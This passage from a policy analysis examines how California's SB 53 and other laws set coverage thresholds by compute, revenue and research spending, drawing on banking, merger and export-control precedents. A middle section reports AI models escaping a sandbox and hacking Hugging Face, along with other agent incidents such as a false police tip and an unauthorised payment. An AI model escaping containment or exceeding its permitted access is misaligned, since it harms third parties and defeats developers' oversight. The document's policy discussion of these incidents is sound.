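| Rowan, an AI developer well behind the frontier | $40 million | After 3.6 years | $200 million | After 2.3 years |
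| Willow, a new lab with a frontier model | None | Not until it has sales | $600 million | After 9 months |

The revenue threshold covers Larch from the start and Linden eventually, but it misses Willow, the only one of the four at the frontier. The research threshold does much better. It would cover Willow almost at once if planned spending counts, as it does in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger. Its main error by the frontier test is covering Rowan, though by the risk test a regulator might welcome that.

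OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, compared with $4.3 billion in revenue, so it was far above both thresholds. Anthropic's research compute alone cost more than $4.4 billion in the first half of 2026.

The Chinese developer Z.ai, whose open-weight model was the most capable of its class at hacking in October 2026, was below both the revenue and research-spending thresholds in 2024. Its Hong Kong listing prospectus reports revenue of about $43 million and research spending of about $305 million that year. If both had doubled every year since, research spending would reach $1.2 billion in 2026, but revenue wouldn't pass $500 million until 2028. At that rate, a law that uses the previous calendar year's revenue, as SB 53 does, wouldn't count Z.ai as a large developer until January 2029.

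### Splitting the company

A company can also stay below a threshold by dividing itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that developers might split research spending among several corporations so that none spends more than $1 billion. But they argue that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one. They also think evasion would be particularly obvious in AI, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

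Two of the methods Ball and Ramakrishnan cite suit the purpose well. American banking law has a common-control test, under which one company controls another if it holds 25% of any class of the other's voting shares, can elect most of its directors or has a controlling influence over it. Labor law has an integrated-enterprise test. In the 1965 Supreme Court case they cite, federal labor law covered a group of radio stations only if their revenues were added together to meet a $100,000 threshold. The Court treated the stations as a single employer because they shared owners, managers and operations.

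The other two, veil piercing and substantive consolidation, are weaker. Veil piercing lets a court hold a company's owners liable for what the company owes. But in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), one of the cases they cite, a taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and New York's highest court found that the complaint didn't justify holding him personally liable. Substantive consolidation pools the assets and debts of related companies in bankruptcy, but the appeals court refused to allow it in *In re Owens Corning* (2005), which they also cite. Courts usually apply both doctrines after something has gone wrong, whereas an AI developer needs to know in advance whether a law covers it.

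Legislators would do better to write the common-control test into the trigger. SB 53 does something similar by counting the revenue of a company's affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample language refers only to "an individual or entity", so a legislature that copied it would leave courts to decide when to treat related companies as one developer.

With such a clause, their reply is convincing for the largest developers. To keep every part below $1 billion a year, Anthropic would have to split its research among at least nine companies that were independent in practice as well as on paper. It could hardly do that and still run a single research program. A company like Rowan, which is just below the threshold and much less closely watched, could more easily delay a large chip order until January or move some work to a partner.

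Control tests also don't help much when the companies are separate. Suppose two start-ups, Aspen and Yew, have different owners and managers and each spend $800 million a year on research. They agree to divide up the experiments and share every result. Together they run a $1.6 billion program, but neither controls the other, so both are exempt. They may not be trying to evade the law, since companies often share research to save money. A legislature could count joint projects toward both partners' totals, but it would then have to decide how much cooperation makes a project joint. A contributor to a16z's article doubts that anyone can clearly separate what belongs to one AI company from what belongs to another.

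A developer can also relabel its spending without changing its structure. Dean and Larsen find capabilities research hard to define precisely, even for a company trying to report it honestly. They worry most about companies using outside compute or misclassifying capabilities work, and note that this can happen without explicit deception. They had in mind a system for verifying an AI slowdown, which would give companies a much stronger motive to cheat than a transparency law does. But the same ambiguities would affect any trigger based on research spending.

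### The bank that outgrew its rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter standards for American bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to banks with more than $100 billion. Supporters argued that banks below $250 billion were less likely to endanger the financial system.

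Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 tested that argument. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review, the bank grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10. Fears of a general run then led the government to guarantee even uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend.

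The Federal Reserve also worked out that, under the old rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have faced its first Fed-run stress test in 2020. Under the new rules, the first was due in 2024, a year after the bank failed. The old rules would also have required the bank to hold about $8 billion more in easily sold assets in December 2022, and about $14 billion more by February 2023.

Under the old rules, that second requirement applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, not at the $50 billion threshold. Silicon Valley Bank passed the foreign-exposure figure in 2020, so the foreign-exposure test would have caught a risk that the size test missed. The Fed adds that the bank might have managed its size and foreign exposure to stay below the old thresholds.

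Stricter rules may not have saved the bank. An extra $14 billion is small next to $40 billion in withdrawals in one day, and the Fed concludes only that higher standards would probably have made the bank more resilient. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) notes that the Fed's severe stress scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, while the bank lost money because rates rose. Some observers therefore blamed poor supervision more than the threshold. Bowman also says examiners had lost sight of the bank's most serious risks.

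The banking precedent gives company-based triggers some support, since total assets are easy to check and a single threshold lasted eight years. But it also shows that a company can grow faster than stricter rules take effect. Stricter standards began to apply to Silicon Valley Bank in 2021, but long transition periods postponed many of them. AI developers can grow even faster than the bank, whose assets tripled in two years. Anthropic's compute spending has quadrupled in one. If a law relies on the previous year's accounts and then allows a long transition, a new frontier developer could be exempt from some duties for most of its growth.

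Legal structure also affected which banks the rules covered, even without any evasion. Most of the stricter standards applied to bank holding companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that Signature Bank had no holding company, so it was exempt from those standards.

The analogy with AI fails in two ways. A bank's assets are a fairly direct measure of how much money others could lose if it fails, but an AI developer's budget is a poor measure of how much harm its model could do. A government can also stop a bank run by guaranteeing deposits, but it has no comparable way to recall an open-weight model.

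### A threshold that rises every year

Merger law shows one way to keep a dollar threshold up to date. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the US government before completing large mergers. The main deal-size threshold was $15 million until 2001, when an amendment raised it to $50 million. Since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted it every year for growth in gross national product. It rose from $53.1 million in 2005 to $133.9 million in 2026, an average of about 4.5% a year.

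Indexing a threshold prevents the sudden jumps that come from leaving it unchanged for decades. Reported deals fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, partly because a merger boom had ended but largely because the threshold had more than tripled. The economist Thomas Wollmann later found that mergers between competitors became more common among deals that no longer had to be reported. The government could still challenge a harmful merger below the threshold, but it was less likely to hear about one in time.

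Bank regulators are now moving toward indexing too:

- The FDIC proposed adjusting certain thresholds every two years for consumer prices.
- The Fed is drafting a five-year adjustment for its own fixed-dollar thresholds, some of which haven't changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).
- Bowman has suggested using nominal GDP, which rises with both inflation and economic growth. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates the effect on the Fed's main bank categories, and the $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion.

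In October, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed also plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. Coming after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, the plan shows that updating a threshold is also a political choice about whom to exempt.

This kind of indexing would work well for Linden but make little difference for Rowan. If the thresholds rose 4.5% a year, Linden would take more than a century to reach the revenue threshold, instead of 10.5 years. Rowan's spending doubles every year, so it would pass the research threshold only two months later than with fixed thresholds.

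A legislature could index the research threshold to AI spending instead. At Anthropic's fourfold growth rate, $1 billion would become $64 billion after three years. That would exempt Rowan, but also Willow, whose spending would have reached only $4.8 billion. The merger threshold doesn't have this problem because the size of a deal that matters to competition grows roughly with the economy. The budget needed to produce a dangerous model isn't tied to GDP in this way, and better algorithms may be lowering it.

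### Limits on computer exports

American export controls on computers show how quickly a technical threshold may need revision. In the 1990s the government measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From January 1996, sales to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS, with a lower limit for military buyers. As ordinary computers improved, the government announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002, when the limit reached 190,000 MTOPS. The civilian limit had risen 27-fold in six years, or about 73% a year.

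Those increases didn't fix the measure. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link several less powerful computers. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

Something similar happened with AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with connections slow enough to meet the rules. A year later the government rewrote the limits to cover the A800.

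The export limit on computers had to be raised five times in less than three years, while Congress changed the $50 billion bank threshold once in eight years. That contrast is the best historical support for Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that company-based triggers need revising less often. But AI budgets grow faster than bank assets generally do. Anthropic's compute spending has grown much faster than the export limit ever had to rise.

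The comparison with export controls also understates the problem with compute thresholds. Officials could raise the export limit as computers improved, since a 7,000-MTOPS machine did roughly the same work in 2002 as in 1996. Regulators have reason to lower a compute threshold as training methods improve, because the same amount of compute can then produce a more capable model.

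## California's combined trigger in 2026 and the proposals to revise it

California has to decide soon whether to lower its compute threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to send the legislature its first recommendations on the law's definitions by January 1, 2027. In July 2026, two AI models hacked another company without triggering the law's reporting rule. The governor has since proposed much broader changes.

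### One large company with four models

Suppose a company called Hawthorn has $12 billion in yearly revenue and four models:

| Model | Training operations | Use | Frontier model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 2 × 10^26 | Last year's main product | Yes |
| H2 | 8 × 10^25 | This year's main product, more capable than H1 | No |
| H3 | 4 × 10^25 | Unreleased hacking agent that tests Hawthorn's own security | No |
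| H4 | 5 × 10^24 | Small open-weight model | No |

Hawthorn is a frontier developer because it trained H1, and a large one because of its revenue, so it must publish a safety framework. But according to the California Assembly's summary of current law, the framework applies to the developer's frontier models, and H1 is Hawthorn's only one. Hawthorn must also give the state summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The California Legislature limited that duty to frontier models too, so H3 is exempt. Because H2 is not a frontier model, Hawthorn can release it without a transparency report, even though it is the company's best model.

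The whistleblower protections in the California Legislature's *SB 53* are broader because they concern the frontier developer's "activities" and not just one model. An engineer who warned the state about H3 might therefore have legal protection, although Hawthorn has no duty to report on H3.

A company can also keep its status under the law after its duties end, because the law covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. If Hawthorn retired H1 next year, it would apparently still be a large frontier developer but have no frontier model for the framework to apply to. SB 53 would then pass the same-firms test but have very little effect.

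Earlier drafts gave the state more power to fix this. In July 2025, a California Assembly analysis described a bill that combined the compute threshold with a revenue test, to spare start-ups, and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking. By September, according to the California Assembly (2025), legislators had responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and replacing the attorney general's power with a yearly advisory report.

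### Why the Hugging Face hack fell outside the law

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed this itself and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

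"Threshold" could mean the amount of computation or the seriousness of the incident, and each would need a different change to the law. If Hawthorn's H3 broke into another company, Hawthorn would have no duty to report it even if people died, because H3 isn't a frontier model. If H1 did the same and nobody was hurt, H1 would count as a frontier model, but the incident probably wouldn't be serious enough to trigger the reporting duty.

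SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's parameters
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a frontier model
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

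Breaking into a software platform doesn't normally injure anyone, so the three kinds of incident that require harm would have excluded the hack however much computation the models had used. The compute threshold could have been decisive only for the kind that involves deception, and even then a lawyer could dispute whether escaping a sandbox counts as deceiving the developer.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead. That bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. But SB 1047 had the same threshold of 10^26 operations and added a cost condition, so it could have covered the hack only if OpenAI's models were above that threshold. Wiener's complaint therefore makes sense only if the problem was SB 53's definition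 of an incident.

OpenAI's request supports this reading. On August 21 it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. It wants SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. That change would not cover the two models if they had used too few operations to count as frontier models. The request isn't proof, because OpenAI may prefer to leave the compute threshold where it is.

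SB 53 also leaves a gap during training. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. A model that has used 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations is arguably not yet a frontier model, although it may already be able to hack.

According to McCandlish, California's November review held that the 10^26 threshold kept incidents like this one out of scope. The three main recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) fit the other explanation better. They include wider incident reporting and independent testing during training, but no change to the compute threshold. The threshold may still have been a second obstacle, depending on how many operations went into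 the two models. But only lowering it to 10^25 would probably not have made the hack reportable.

### What OpenAI and the governor want to change

OpenAI proposes narrowly defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Nobody would need to prove that any damage occurred. The definition would cover the Hugging Face hack and probably Gemini's break-ins in May. It would not cover the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the police, and it might not cover the unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet. The Medicare breach is borderline because OpenAI had set the agent to work on a research question and might not have regarded that as training or evaluation.

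Newsom's proposals go much further. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on independent verification, shutdown powers and incident reporting. The state published them on November 18. They would widen reporting and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and cap the development and use of AI systems that design their own successors without human input.

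The announcement also calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, those standards would need no coverage trigger and would apply to every start-up that fine-tunes a small model, which the legislature wanted to avoid when it passed SB 53. But the announcement also refers to oversight of *powerful* models, so a bill based on it would presumably still have to define which models those are.

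That decision would matter more under the new proposals than it does today. Under SB 53, a company covered by mistake has to publish documents and report serious incidents. Under the proposals, it could have to use outside testers at every stage of its work. Heim and Koessler defended a crude compute filter on the assumption that it would trigger only light duties, so their argument offers little support for using 10^26, or any other number of operations, to decide who must undergo continuous testing.

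Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But California bills usually take effect the following January, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). An urgency clause can speed this up but needs a two-thirds vote. AVERI, a nonprofit focused on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

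A bill passed in 2027 would thus normally apply from January 2028, about thirteen months from now. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 7 × 10^25 operations today would take about 10^25 by then. At the slowest rate in the earlier comparison, 1.9-fold a year, it would take about 3.5 × 10^25. Legislators choosing a threshold in the spring would have to allow for this decline.

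### The yearly review of definitions

The Department of Technology separately reviews the trigger itself. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a deadline every January through 2039. The department can only make recommendations, so the definitions stay as they are until the legislature acts.

The statute also gives the department a goal for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are well resourced. These goals amount to the frontier test. They exclude a company two years behind the frontier that has a dangerous open-weight model, so the department could meet all three goals and still recommend definitions that fail the risk test.

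The California Department of Technology must also consider whether:

- a company can tell before training or deployment whether the law will cover it
- the definitions are simple to apply
- someone other than the developer can verify the answer
- the definitions match those in federal law or international standards

Annual revenue does well on the first three of these criteria. Training compute used to do well too, but outsiders misjudged Anthropic's totals all year, and a cloud provider can't see the earlier models that a distilled model learned from. A capability test gives little early warning because a developer can't run it until there is a model to test.

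The department stopped accepting public comments on June 1, 2026, almost two months before the Hugging Face hack and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about its training totals. Commenters therefore didn't have the best evidence now available on either the reporting rule or the compute threshold.

### A lower threshold and who would pay for it

On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, renewed his criticism of Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued the leading models are at roughly 10^27, about 100 times the threshold, and that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb.

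Anthropic's disclosure four days later undermines the comparison. If most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, not 100 times. Sacks's figure may well be right for other companies' largest runs. If so, leading developers differ by a factor of ten or more in the computation they use, and any threshold close to the largest runs is a poor guide to who is at the frontier.

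His point about costs is better, because an outside audit costs about the same whether a company has forty employees or forty thousand. But the point is weaker against SB 53, whose duties are lighter. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, developers that meet only the compute test can publish a higher-level summary instead of the full transparency report.

A law can also apply the lower threshold only to large developers and keep 10^26 operations for everyone else. The table compares the two versions with current law, using SB 53's $500 million revenue test to identify large developers. "Light" means a short report on each new frontier model and a duty to report serious incidents, and "full" adds the safety framework. For Larch, the retail chain that adapts an open-weight model, the base model's computation counts toward the threshold.

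| Developer | Largest run | Revenue | SB 53 today | 10^25 for everyone | 10^25 for large developers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, at the frontier with efficient methods | 5 × 10^25 | $6 billion | Exempt | Full | Full |
| Elm, a start-up with one very large run | 2 × 10^26 | None | Light | Light | Light |
| Dogwood, a start-up that learned Alder's methods | 5 × 10^25 | $5 million | Exempt | Light | Exempt |
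| Rowan, well behind the frontier | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | Exempt | Light | Exempt |
| Larch, a retail chain | 4 × 10^25 | $20 billion | Exempt | Full | Full |

Limiting the lower compute threshold to large developers answers most of Sacks's objection, since start-ups like Rowan stay exempt, and it is close to what he asked for in October. It doesn't help ordinary corporations, though. The lower the threshold, the more open-weight models exceed it, and the more companies like Larch come under a safety law because of revenue from unrelated products such as shoes. As in Airbnb's case, research spending would be a better company test than revenue.

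Under the frontier test, a 10^25 threshold for large developers clearly improves on current law because it covers Alder. It fails the risk test if Dogwood's model is dangerous, because only the version that applies to all developers would cover Dogwood. Neither version would keep covering models of a fixed capability for very long. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about fifteen months of progress, and thirteen of those months would pass before an ordinary California bill took effect.

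### Relative and capability-based definitions

A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run, avoids having to choose a new number every year. But if the largest run is 10^27 operations, as Sacks's figure suggests, the threshold would be 10^26, the same as in SB 53, and most of the year's Claude models would still be exempt.

Measuring distance from the most *capable* model would fix that. On the index Raschka used, a law covering models within 40 points of the leader would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 31 points behind, but not Ergo, which is 45 behind. If the next leading model scored 12 points higher, the law would no longer cover Kimi, although anyone who had downloaded it could still do everything with it that they could before. This kind of trigger fails the risk test more badly as the leaders pull ahead, though it passes the frontier test almost by definition.

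A law could instead use a fixed capability as its trigger, covering any model that can carry out a specified cyberattack or help a novice with a specified step in making a weapon. It would keep covering dangerous models however little they cost to make, and it would cover more developers every year if the capability spread. This definition meets the risk test better than any other.

California has been sympathetic to this idea. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it singled out large models regardless of their risk. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, the experts he commissioned to write a report agreed that a law should take other factors into account. But Dogwood has no reason to run the tests if the law doesn't cover it yet. A state agency could instead test popular open-weight models after their release and warn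 people about them, though it couldn't stop them from being downloaded by then.

The EU combines a numerical threshold with the Commission's judgment. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it can consider the model's test results, size, autonomy and how many people and businesses use it. This makes the trigger better by the risk test but less predictable, because a company could not know in advance whether the Commission would designate its model.

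Direct measures of danger are much more usable once an agency has a finished model and test results, though they don't work as a coverage trigger. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

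### Who can change the number

Another option is to keep the compute threshold but make it easier to change. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. In California, the Department of Technology would ordinarily report in January, the legislature would pass a bill over the following months, and the new definition would take effect the next January. If the department's first report recommended a lower threshold, the change would therefore take effect about a year later, roughly twice the EU's maximum objection period of six months.

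The attorney general's rulemaking power in the July 2025 draft would have been closer to the European approach. Legislators had reason to be wary of it, because one elected official would have both enforced the law and decided which companies had to follow it. They could have limited the power, for example by letting the attorney general lower the threshold at most tenfold between legislative sessions, or only for companies above the revenue threshold.

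Even with a quicker procedure, a single threshold would not suit both an efficient developer and a wasteful one. The procedure also depends on officials having recent training totals, which companies mostly keep secret. SB 53 could require large developers to report the totals for all their models to the state in confidence. This would add little burden and give the yearly review better data than outsiders' estimates.

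### Whether SB 53 needs a compute threshold at all

SB 53's revenue test couldn't be used alone, because it would cover every large company, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger of $1 billion in research spending could replace both of the law's tests. It would cover Hawthorn and Alder and exempt Larch, but it would also exempt Elm, which SB 53 covers now.

The simplest way to keep Elm covered is to change "and" to "or". SB 53 applies its full duties to a company that exceeds the compute threshold *and* has enough revenue. A revised law could apply them to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research, and keep the lighter duties for any other company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer would then stay covered even if better algorithms reduced the compute it needed. The compute threshold would remain as a backstop for newcomers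 that make one very large run, and it would do little harm as it went out of date. Dogwood would still be exempt from both sets of duties, so this design needs another measure for the risk test, such as state testing of open-weight models.

The law would still need a rule for which of Hawthorn's models its framework must cover. Otherwise Hawthorn might have to assess a tiny speech-to-text model. Computation is a reasonable measure for this, and the threshold could be far lower than 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^24 would include all four of Hawthorn's models. Start-ups wouldn't be affected, because the company test would already exempt them, and a mistake would give a large company some extra paperwork.

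Incident reporting doesn't need a compute threshold for companies that the law already covers. If H3 hacks into a hospital, the amount of compute used to train it doesn't indicate how serious the break-in was. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy, and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A rule that exempts Hawthorn's newest product and its hacking agent works against that purpose. The state could instead require large developers to report any incident above a set level of seriousness, whichever of their models caused it, including break-ins that injure nobody.
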